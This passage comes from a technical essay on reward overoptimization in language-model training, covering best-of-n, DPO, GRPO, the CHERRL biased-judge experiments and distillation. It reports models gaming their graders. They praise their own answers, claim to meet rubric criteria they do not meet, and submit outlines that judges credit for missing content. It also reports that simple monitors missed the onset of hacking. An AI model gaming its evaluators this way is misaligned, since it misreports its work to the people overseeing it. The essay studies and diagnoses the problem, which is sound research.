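provided n is large enough relative to C. Here R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the grader's average squared error on the base policy's outputs. C measures how thinly the base policy covers the good responses. It is the average, over the outputs of π*, of how many times likelier π* makes each one than the base policy does. If π* returns only correct answers and the base policy is right 30 per cent of the time, C is about 3.3.

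The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second term grows with n, and its form follows from the n-times ceiling. If no output becomes more than n times as likely, the average squared error among the winners is at most n times the average before selection. For a grader with ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.08 at n = 64 and 0.9 at n = 8,192, ignoring constants.

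This is a worst case. For the one-in-a-million output, with an error of 1, the second term gives 0.008 at n = 64, but the real loss is at most 0.000064. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √(nε²), up to logarithmic factors. In these cases, the grader's errors fall on responses that the base policy rarely produces and that therefore appear only when n is large. A developer can't easily tell which situation applies, because ε² is an average over ordinary outputs and doesn't show where the errors lie. The right n may also differ from prompt to prompt, so the developer can't simply look it up.

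As the theory predicts, the quality of the grader matters a great deal in experiments. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt, drew subsamples from them, and used four reward models as graders. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under the weakest grader first rose with n and then fell, while the score that grader gave kept rising. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern in 2022. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy at n = 8,192 relative to the base policy, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model.

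| Grader (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 3.3 ± 4.0 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 41.7 ± 4.4 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 16.2 ± 6.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

Only one entry is clearly negative. With a decent grader, choosing among thousands of samples still improved the policy's performance substantially, though some smaller n may have improved it more. But the drop on GSM8K shows that selection can overoptimize. Phi-3-Mini could already write every one of those wrong answers, and no training took place, so selection at a very large n can itself be exploitation.

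In best-of-n, the number of samples sets both how hard the developer searches and how far any output's probability can rise. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It accepts a response with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a cutoff, and a second parameter sets the slope. No output's probability can then rise by more than a factor of roughly R divided by that parameter, however many samples the developer draws. With the weakest grader on GSM8K, the method changed the loss of 5.6 per cent into a gain of 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the two strongest graders, it did about as well as plain best-of-n or slightly worse.

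Later papers mostly look for gentler ways to select outputs, or for advance warning of problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a soft version of best-of-n that can be adjusted anywhere between sampling from the base model and always taking the top score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to doubtful scores, without changing the reward model. It tries to take advantage of the fact that real graders are often not wrong in the worst possible way. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a pre-deployment audit that looks for warning signs in how well the grader is calibrated in the tail. The audit requires independent verification of the true answers, which developers tend to lack on open-ended questions.

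### Correlates and causes of a high score

Selection can overoptimize too, so it may not be any safer than reinforcement learning. Commenters on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argued about this under Buck's (2022) post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. Buck did not think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was worse than prompting a model or filtering its outputs. Filtering means sampling answers and keeping those that score well, so best-of-n is one form of it.

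The commenter davidad disagreed. Human raters rely on proxies, such as whether an answer looks well reasoned. In a language model's training text, writing that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other facts. He argued that filtering preserves this correlation, while reinforcement learning applies pressure to break it.

His claim about filtering can be stated exactly. Best-of-n selects only by score, so it changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of outputs at each score. If 80 per cent of the base policy's answers with a score of nine are correct, then so are 80 per cent of the winners with a score of nine. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, because an update to the weights can produce a new kind of answer that also scores nine.

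Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, worked out an example in which a model mixes three components and the developer can measure only persuasiveness. The first component makes statements both truer and more persuasive, the second only truer, and the third only more persuasive. The components have equal weights and equal variances, and their average strengths are 1, 1 and 2, so the model's outputs average 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. Filtering the outputs until persuasiveness reaches 2, which takes the best of roughly 40 samples, raises average truth to about 1.17. Training that adjusts the weights instead puts all the weight on the third component, because it gives the most persuasiveness per unit of weight. Persuasiveness again reaches 2, but truth falls to zero. Marks concluded that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever *causes* a high reward, while filtering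 selects for whatever is correlated with one.

He didn't give the example much weight himself. Its components are invented, and it produces no Goodhart problem under best-of-n, even though Buck had pointed out that extremal Goodhart does occur there. Paul Christiano added that the fixed total weight prevents the trained model from becoming both truer and more persuasive, so training was bound to look bad.

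Buck's own reply concerned the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence has a known form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

where s is the grader's score. This policy also reweights the base policy by score alone, so it too keeps the mix of outputs at each score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cites later proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning under a KL constraint. On this view davidad's worry applies to training that fails to reach the ideal policy, or that has no penalty. That may well be the usual case, and Marks doubted that a network could represent the ideal policy very accurately.

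Erik Jenner objected that strong enough filtering can also destroy the correlation, through extremal Goodhart. He wondered whether filtering only seems safer because people never filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model. Preserving the mix of answers at each score doesn't help if the highest-scoring answers were bad to begin with. Rohin Shah expected filtering to suffer more from extremal Goodhart than fine-tuning at equal performance, since it can reach a high score only by sampling more and more extreme outputs. davidad considered this a minor concern because he thought some of the answers people approve of most would also be among the most useful. The loss that Huang and colleagues later found on GSM8K supports Jenner's objection, at least for weak graders.

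A further comment, by LawrenceC, showed that best-of-n and the KL-penalized policy can differ sharply even when both only reweight existing outputs. In the comment's example, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Picking a random sentence from those above 99 gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the adversarial one, and so does taking the best of 100 samples. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter how far the adversarial score exceeds the rest. The KL-penalized policy also uses the size of the scores. To keep the adversarial sentence below half of all outputs, the penalty weight β has to exceed about 7,200, which is so strong that the ordinary sentences barely improve, averaging 50.1 instead of 50. With a smaller β, the adversarial sentence makes up most of the outputs.

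LawrenceC noted that clipping the reward would remove such errors. Scores from a judge that rates answers from one to ten are already bounded, so the contrast should be much weaker there. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning regularly reaches outputs more than 30 nats from the base policy, which best-of-n could match only with about 10¹³ samples. He didn't think best-of-n would clearly be safe with that many samples either. Much of filtering's safety in practice therefore seems to come from using far fewer samples.

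### Learning from fixed preference pairs

Selection can also take place once, before training starts, as it does when someone labels the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). If y_w is the preferred answer in a pair and y_l the rejected one, DPO minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

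where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability *relative* to the rejected one. DPO and its relatives, known as direct alignment algorithms, have no separate reward model and don't sample from the policy during training. Whoever labelled the pairs never sees what the trained policy writes. One might therefore expect only inheritance, since there is no live grader to exploit.

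Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, small even for 2024, to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β, with lower values allowing the policy to drift further. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose to a peak and then declined. At low β, the peak often came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest hardly overoptimized when trained with IPO.

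They also measured, for each model, how well an answer's length predicted the change in its log-probability since the start of training. Length predicted more of the change in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected answers. This fits best-of-n, where most of the shift in a common trait comes within the first nat or so. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a policy has avoided a length bias. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but didn't stop the overoptimization, and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole cause.

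The more likely cause is that the loss leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 10 per cent, and training reduces them to 5 and 0.5 per cent. The loss has improved because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, and the data don't determine which ones. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy problem with a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of both sequences in the pair fell. Best-of-n can't do this because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before, whereas training on fixed pairs sets no such limit for answers outside the pairs.

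It would be a stretch to call the result exploitation of a grader, because no grader scored the new outputs during training, so none could have overrated them. The policy extrapolated from the pairs it had, sometimes badly. A win rate that falls as KL rises can therefore have at least two causes, a grader's errors and an underdetermined loss. The win rate here also came from GPT-4, which has its own biases.

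Later work has mainly refined this diagnosis. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, since the policy may rank the known pairs better while moving probability to bad answers outside them. Rafailov and colleagues also found little relation between the loss and the win rate in their experiments. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes over-optimization to the regularization. Near the start of training, the loss behaves like a preference term plus a penalty on squared drift, but it averages that penalty over the answers in the dataset rather than those the policy now writes. The paper corrects for this difference by reweighting the data with importance sampling. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the strength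 of the penalty during training and reports a higher peak than DPO on a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Training on fixed pairs can be less stable than reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to turn requests about sound into equalizer settings, and checked how often the output had a valid format. DPO did badly on this check when the KL penalty was weak, while GRPO produced valid output 100 per cent of the time with no penalty. A valid format is easy to verify, which makes this a favourable case for GRPO. GRPO probably did better because it scores the policy's own outputs, so a malformed output gets a low reward as soon as it appears.

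## How reinforcement learning finds outputs the grader overrates

The feedback that kept GRPO's equalizer settings valid can also reinforce outputs the grader overrates. If the grader scores an output too highly, training makes that output and others like it more common in the next batch.

### Growth from one update to the next

Each GRPO update scores new answers from the current policy and reinforces those that score above their group's average. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) use 64 prompts per batch, 8 answers per prompt and 300 updates, so the policy generates 512 answers per update and 153,600 in total.

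A small example shows how this differs from a single selection. Suppose that 1 per cent of a policy's answers end with a sentence praising the answer, that the grader gives those answers slightly more, and that all answers are otherwise equally good. Suppose also that a single number inside the model controls how often the sentence appears, whatever the prompt. If k of the G answers in a group have the sentence, GRPO gives each of those an advantage of √((G − k)/k). The group's push on the log-odds of the sentence then works out as

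$$\frac{\sqrt{k\,(G-k)}}{G}$$

The push does not depend on the size of the grader's premium, which cancels out. In a group of eight answers, the push is 0.33 when one answer has the sentence, 0.5 when four do, and zero when none or all do.

With a step size of 1, the sentence reaches 7.7 per cent of answers after about 37 updates. Keeping the best of eight samples from the base policy would give the same share, but no more. With reinforcement learning, the sentence appears in half of all answers about eight updates later, and in 90 per cent after just over 50 updates in total. As in repeated rounds of training on best-of-n winners, the n-times ceiling no longer holds, because each gain gives the next update more examples to reward. Growth is slow at first, since only about 8 per cent of the groups contain the sentence, and then speeds up sharply. This may be one reason exploitation often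 seems to appear suddenly in training.

Once every answer in a group has the sentence, the extra score for it no longer distinguishes them, so training stops reinforcing the sentence. But the group's average has also risen, so an answer now needs something else to score above average.

In real groups the answers also differ in quality, so the size of the premium matters. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the premium is 0.01, the sentence initially spreads roughly 25 times more slowly than in the example. It still spreads because the premium, unlike the differences in quality, always favors answers that contain the sentence.

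In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies how the optimal policy depends on the reward. The value of the best achievable behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, but the behaviour itself can change abruptly. If two answers tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. Adding 0.01 to one score makes that answer the only optimal one, however good the other one is. Xu proves that adding a reward for randomness makes the optimal policy change continuously. With a weight of 0.1 on that reward, the same 0.01 difference would raise the favoured answer's share only from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. The theorem concerns the optimum, and real training may stop well before it. But open-ended questions often have many equally good answers, so even a very small bias in the grader could determine which of them the policy ends up writing.

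### Outputs the policy never writes

Each update uses only answers that the policy wrote. If an overrated kind of answer never appears in a group, the grader never scores it, and nothing reinforces it directly. An answer with a base rate of one in a million has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 153,600 samples, if its rate stays the same. The grader could therefore greatly overrate such an answer without affecting that run.

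In the small example, the time to takeoff is roughly inversely proportional to the base rate.

| Base rate of the sentence | Updates until half of all answers have it |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 45 |
| 0.1% | about 390 |
| 0.01% | about 3,800 |
| 0.0001% | about 380,000 |

The step size was arbitrary, so only the ratios between these figures are meaningful. They suggest that a training run of ordinary length can pick up a moderately rare error but will probably miss a very rare one.

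A policy can reach a very rare output through less rare ones. Suppose one in a thousand answers praises itself and, independently, one in a thousand cites an invented guideline, so one in a million does both. If the grader rewards only the combination, the combination needs about 380,000 updates to take off. If the grader gives a little extra for either feature alone, each can spread separately in about 390 updates. Once each feature appears in half of all answers, a quarter have both. Best-of-n at a moderate n can't take this route, because it always samples from the original policy, in which both features are rare.

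Whether training exploits a grader's error depends on the error's size, how often the policy already produces outputs similar to the ones the grader overrates, and whether those similar outputs also score well. If a developer samples a thousand answers from the base policy and finds nothing wrong, this only rules out fairly common features as a first step toward exploiting the error.

### CHERRL: a judge with a known bias

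Researchers can't easily observe reinforcement learning finding overrated outputs in an ordinary run, because they don't know the true quality of the answers or all the grader's biases. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL to address this by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks the answer for one chosen trait and adds 0.5 if it finds it. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy, Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the sum of the two scores. The first judge's score, called the clean score, only approximates quality. When two of the researchers scored outputs from 24 sampled training steps, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

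They tested each of four traits on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable constraints. *Lexical* bias favoured certain words or phrases, such as "empower" in one dataset and "feel free" in the other. *Tone* bias favoured blessings and similar warm closings, *self-praise* favoured statements that the answer is good, and *format* bias favoured a fixed structure, in practice one with three parts. Six of the eight runs led to hacking, with the total score rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

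To date the onset, Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the total score and the clean score, and the share of outputs with the trait among those with a total score of at least 0.99. They smoothed both over five steps, then paired each of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four share thresholds (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent). For each pair, they found the first step at which the gap and the share had both passed their thresholds. The onset is the most frequent of these twelve steps. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one output in five already earns it, so the onset comes well after the first rewarded example, probably on the steep part of the growth curve.

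| Dataset | Trait | Odds ratio between trait and success | Onset step (range of candidates) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
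| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |

The benchmark is HealthBench itself for the models trained on it, and IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the others.

#### Why some traits take hold early

Wang and colleagues call the time to onset a bias's *discoverability*, and they relate it to the odds ratio in the table. They calculate this ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that answers with the trait succeed more often than answers without it. Onset tended to come later when the ratio was lower. Their explanation is that a trait that accompanies good answers spreads along with them, while the rest of the reward works against a trait that accompanies bad answers.

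If they are right, the model first picks up a trait that ordinary good answers already show, and the trait then becomes common enough for the bonus to drive its further spread. Selection among existing outputs would then lead to amplification and then to exploitation, with no clear break between them. The ratios support only a weaker version of this. The three traits with the earliest onsets were roughly neutral, with ratios of 0.91 to 1.09. Their link to answer quality did not noticeably help them spread, but it did not hold them back either, whereas self-praise clearly went with worse answers.

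The evidence is also limited to six runs. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83, but much of it comes from the two self-praise runs, and among the other four it is only −0.4. The ratio also varies by chance between repeat runs. For lexical bias on HealthBench, it was 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87 with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, although the bonus should hardly have mattered so early. We can therefore conclude very little from differences like the one between 0.86 and 0.91.

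A low odds ratio also doesn't obviously explain a 400-step delay in onset. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 35 per cent of those with it do. The bonus is worth half the scale, so an answer with self-praise should still usually score above its group's average. Rarity may explain more of the delay. The odds ratio doesn't measure how often a trait occurs, and the policy could easily have written self-praise much less often than "feel free to ask". Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is why tone bias on VerInstruct and format bias on HealthBench never led to hacking, and they expect that much longer training might change this.

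Larger bonuses made the biases appear moderately sooner. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, lexical bias on HealthBench began at steps 133, 91 and 70, and format bias on VerInstruct began at steps 316, 301 and 262. More than tripling the bonus brought the onset of format bias forward by only a sixth. This is roughly what one would expect from GRPO's normalization, since beyond a certain size a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

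#### Why some traits spread faster

*Exploitability* is how quickly the trait spreads after onset. In five of the six runs, the trait's frequency rose by at least 40 per cent in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format bias on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the bonus. Lexical bias on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 to 29 steps.

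To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each trait 300 times. It succeeded 100 per cent of the time for lexical bias, 98.7 per cent for tone, 95 per cent for self-praise and 66 per cent for format. They conclude that the policy's ability to produce a trait limits how fast the policy can exploit that trait. This seems plausible, but it rests on one slow run, and a fixed three-part structure may have conflicted with some of the constraints in VerInstruct's prompts.

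The same test shows that the model could already produce all four traits on request, at least most of the time, which is the main limit of CHERRL as evidence about exploitation. In the six runs with hacking, the trait must also have occurred in both good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, because an odds ratio of 0.53 or 1.02 would otherwise be impossible. On VerInstruct, the favoured words appeared at a noticeable rate before the onset. None of these outputs was new, and the researchers had chosen every trait from known biases of judges. CHERRL therefore shows how training takes up and spreads an overrated habit, but it can't show how often training finds an answer that nobody had thought of and that the base policy almost never wrote.

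#### What the hacked models lost

Training on the clean score alone raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six hacked models scored lower than the models trained this way. On HealthBench, the models with lexical and tone bias still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, and only the self-praising model fell below its starting point, to 36.1. All three hacked models trained on VerInstruct ended below their starting point. With a phrase such as "feel free to ask", most of the loss was improvement that the training could otherwise have produced. Self-praise did more damage in both datasets, perhaps because it can replace the content it praises.

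General benchmarks did not always show the damage. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored almost ten points lower on IFBench than the model trained on the clean score, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model judging Arena-Hard rewards some of the same habits.

The change was also hard to see in individual answers. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for the onset without seeing the bonus. The agent could compare early and late outputs, and its estimates fell outside the reference ranges by a total of only 11 steps over the six runs. A simpler monitor judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three outputs from each. It raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs, even when the researchers also gave it the scores. A friendly closing looks normal on a single answer to a health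 question, and a monitor with no record of earlier steps can't detect a change in how often the closing appears.

### Self-praise in real training runs

In CHERRL, the researchers deliberately rewarded self-praise, but it also appeared in at least three other projects where nobody had intended to reward it. The question for each of those three is whether the policy already praised itself before reinforcement learning.

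*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, to follow complicated instructions. A language model acting as verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was 1 if the answer met all of them and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model being trained began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the verifier sometimes passed faulty answers because of them. The all-or-nothing reward probably made this worse, since an answer that passed only because of such a remark received the same reward as a perfect one.

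Changing the verifier changed the policy's output. When asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with at most five exclamation marks, the policy trained with an ordinary copy of Maverick as verifier wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks, announced a revision and started again, repeating this until the text broke off. He and colleagues also trained a verifier on experts' judgments. It agreed with experts much better than the ordinary copy did, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.728 instead of 0.515. The policy trained with this verifier wrote the invitation once, without the display of checking, but still exceeded the limit, using ten exclamation marks.

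He and colleagues also added two criteria to every prompt: the answer had to be complete, and it had to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations. Without these criteria, the policy answered a request for five kindergarten jokes by adding a note to most of them about which requirements the joke met, then repeating the whole set several times. With the criteria, it wrote only the five jokes. They report that the change fully solved the problem in their experiments, though the evidence they show is a comparison of single examples. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists the case among the early signs of hacking under rubric rewards.

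Without a rate for Maverick before training, we can't tell whether training amplified existing habits or produced new ones. The two habits may well have different origins. Chat models sometimes explain how an answer meets a request, so the notes on the jokes look like amplification. An invitation that keeps starting over until the text ends looks more like something the model would rarely have written before training. Both comparisons still show that the grader mattered, because the policy's behaviour changed with the verifier or its criteria.

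In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, and the model learned to produce outputs that the grader overrated. The problem was worst in the early stages, when training concentrated on a few abilities. The researchers examined the outputs with unusually high rewards, found recurring patterns, and built a filter for two of them. The filter gives a score of zero to any answer that opens with praise for the user's question or includes praise for the answer itself, often in a closing note. They report that this removed the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training pointless, and that they could then train for longer.

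The account of the filter also omits the base rates, which again probably differ between the two patterns. "This is a great question" is a stock phrase of chat assistants, so the base policy very likely used it already, and a slight bias toward it in the judge's scores would have been enough for training to reinforce it. A note certifying that the answer follows the latest guidelines is less common. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues searched among the highest-scoring outputs, so they would have found either pattern without learning which was common before training. Scoring the untrained model's outputs in the same way would have shown this with little extra work.

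The third case comes closer to an answer. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the training judge. One model first learned from the written answers of a teacher that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric. The other model wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both models then trained on the judge's scores.

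After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword and phrase search flagged 75.2 per cent of the first model's answers, and 1.7 per cent of the second model's, for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length. One of the first model's answers was supposed to derive a probability distribution from physics. The quoted part states that the derivation is present, that the answer is at least 7,000 words long and that it meets the rubric criteria. The judge gave the answer full marks, and gave 0.648 to the second model's answer, which contained actual formulas. When Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404 and the second model's from 0.894 to 0.889.

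Their explanation is that the teacher's answers already contained some of these claims. The first model copied them, and reinforcement learning made them more common because the judge treated them as evidence. If so, the model first inherited the claims, often enough for reinforcement learning to find them, and then learned to exploit the judge with them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's text, because the two preparations also differed in other ways, such as how varied the model's answers remained afterwards.

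This explanation doesn't fully account for a further run, in which the researchers left out the instruction to maximize the score when they generated the teacher's answers. After reinforcement learning, the policy produced outlines of answers, and the judge gave them credit for content they didn't contain. The teacher's wording may have influenced which of the judge's errors the policy found first, but the judge evidently made more than one kind of error.

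## When distillation itself turns into exploitation

In offline distillation, the student is trained on text that the teacher has already written. The teacher, like a reward model, is only a stand-in for good answers, so a student that fits it closely enough might learn its mistakes at the expense of what it gets right. That would be worse than copying the teacher's style, which is the most harm one would expect from a process that looks passive.

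### A teacher with an oracle behind it

Checking for this requires comparing the student with something better than the teacher. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) added a third model, the *oracle*, and treated its answers as the truth. The oracle was Google's 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, and the teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters. Teacher and student both trained first on some of the oracle's answers, such as summaries of 25,000 news articles. The student then learned from the teacher alone, on 200,000 articles, by matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Other runs used English-to-German translation and a collection of general instructions.

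*Teacher hacking* occurs when a student's distribution moves closer to the teacher's but further from the oracle's. The distance to the teacher acts as the proxy score and the distance to the oracle as the gold score, though for both distances lower is better.

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 250-million-parameter student for 50 passes through one fixed set of summaries. The student's distance to the teacher kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. The rise did not appear when the teacher wrote new summaries for each batch, or when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied only its probabilities. Training on the fixed set for only one to three passes also did no harm.

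A developer has no oracle, so Tiapkin and colleagues looked for a sign in the distance to the teacher alone. With fresh data, this distance d shrinks roughly as a power of the training time k:

$$d(k) \approx a\,k^{-c}$$

This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With fixed data, the curve departed from the line about when the distance to the oracle began to rise. This is an easy check, but a developer would need a second run with fresh data, or a reliable extrapolation, to know where the line should have gone.

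### Exploitation or overfitting?

Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a student does well on its training data and badly on new prompts. They measured both distances on held-out prompts, where the student was still getting closer to the teacher.

However, the changes that helped (fewer passes, more answers per prompt and more varied prompts) are also standard remedies for overfitting. Replacing one answer to each prompt with five answers to each of a fifth of the prompts hardly changed the training loss or the distance to the teacher, but it increased the distance to the oracle. Students trained on fresh data also ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle than students trained on fixed data. If closeness to a flawed teacher did the damage, the students trained on fresh data should have ended up farther from the oracle. Repeated training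 on the same text therefore seems the more likely cause, with the damage visible in the distance to the oracle before it is obvious in the distance to the teacher.

The definition also covers plain inheritance. Tiapkin and colleagues note that if a student starts out closer to the oracle than its teacher is, learning from that teacher is enough to move it away. Neither case involves exploiting a grader, because in the fixed-data runs the teacher never scored anything the student wrote.

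### On-policy distillation and the "unhackable" signal

In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher does score what the student writes. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token, given the student's text up to that point. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by an AI company, gives each token the advantage

$$A_t = \ln T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

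where T is again the teacher and π the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. Averaged over the tokens the student might write at that point, the advantage is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. This is the *reverse* KL, because the average runs over the student's choices, whereas in offline distillation it runs over the teacher's.

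The method is effectively reinforcement learning. Minimizing the reverse KL is the same as maximizing the average of ln T plus a bonus for randomness, so the teacher's log-probability is the reward. Thinking Machines implemented it by changing one line of existing reinforcement-learning code. The method is popular because it takes little compute. The Qwen3 Technical Report gives a score of 74.4 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6 per cent after 17,920 GPU hours of ordinary reinforcement learning.

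Thinking Machines also calls the reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, in the sense that low KL always means "a high probability of desirable behavior from the teacher model's point of view". By this claim, a student can't get a good score by doing something the teacher would not do. If so, the only risk would be inheritance, since a student with low KL will also have any bad habits the teacher has.

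For whole responses, this follows from the mathematics. Suppose 2 per cent of the teacher's own answers run on until they hit a length limit. If the student's KL divergence from the teacher over whole responses is 0.1 nats, at most about 11 per cent of the student's answers can hit the limit. A student that always hit it would have a divergence of 3.9 nats. But over 8,000 tokens, that is only 0.0005 nats per token, so a low average per token guarantees very little about a long answer.

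Training doesn't fully minimize the divergence of whole responses either. That would require the update for each token to include all the disagreement that comes after it. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers avoid this. In the worst case, the variance of such an update grows with the fourth power of the response length, compared with the square if each token is scored only on its own disagreement. Thinking Machines also found no practical benefit in counting later tokens. The usual update therefore scores each token separately and takes the preceding text as given, even if that text is already flawed.

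In the article's example, a small Qwen3 model is asked about ice cubes in a frying pan and does arithmetic, overlooking that the ice melts. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, penalizes the tokens that start the wrong approach but not the final wrong answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it.

### Agreement inside a loop

Repetition is a more serious case, because a repeated sentence becomes easier to predict each time. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with on-policy distillation, and more and more responses ended in loops. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8 per cent before training to 48.4 per cent after.

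To see how the teacher scores looping text, they took the repeating unit from each looping response and built prefixes that contained it different numbers of times. They then compared the student's and teacher's probabilities on the same following tokens. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the two models 63-fold. In one loop, the median divergence was 0.0004 nats, close to perfect agreement. The teacher also became more certain of its prediction, and when they had it continue the student's loops, it kept looping in 93 per cent of cases.

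This refutes the claim that the signal developers actually use is "unhackable", since text that no one would want can get a nearly perfect score token by token. The test also shows that once a student is in a loop, the teacher's scores do little to move it out. It doesn't show that training creates loops in order to lower the KL, and an update that scores each token separately doesn't reward a token for leading to later agreement between student and teacher.

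Fu and colleagues describe a similar decline in a single run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned mathematics and a household simulation game together. The student first kept reasoning after it had a valid answer, then repeated "wait", and eventually drifted into malformed Chinese. The teacher still gave many of these tokens a high probability. This is a selected case, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the over-long reasoning may reflect the teacher's own habits, so that part would be inheritance. In their separate run on mathematics alone, ordinary on-policy distillation still raised the average score from 28.2 to 36.4.

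### Scores that rise as answers get worse

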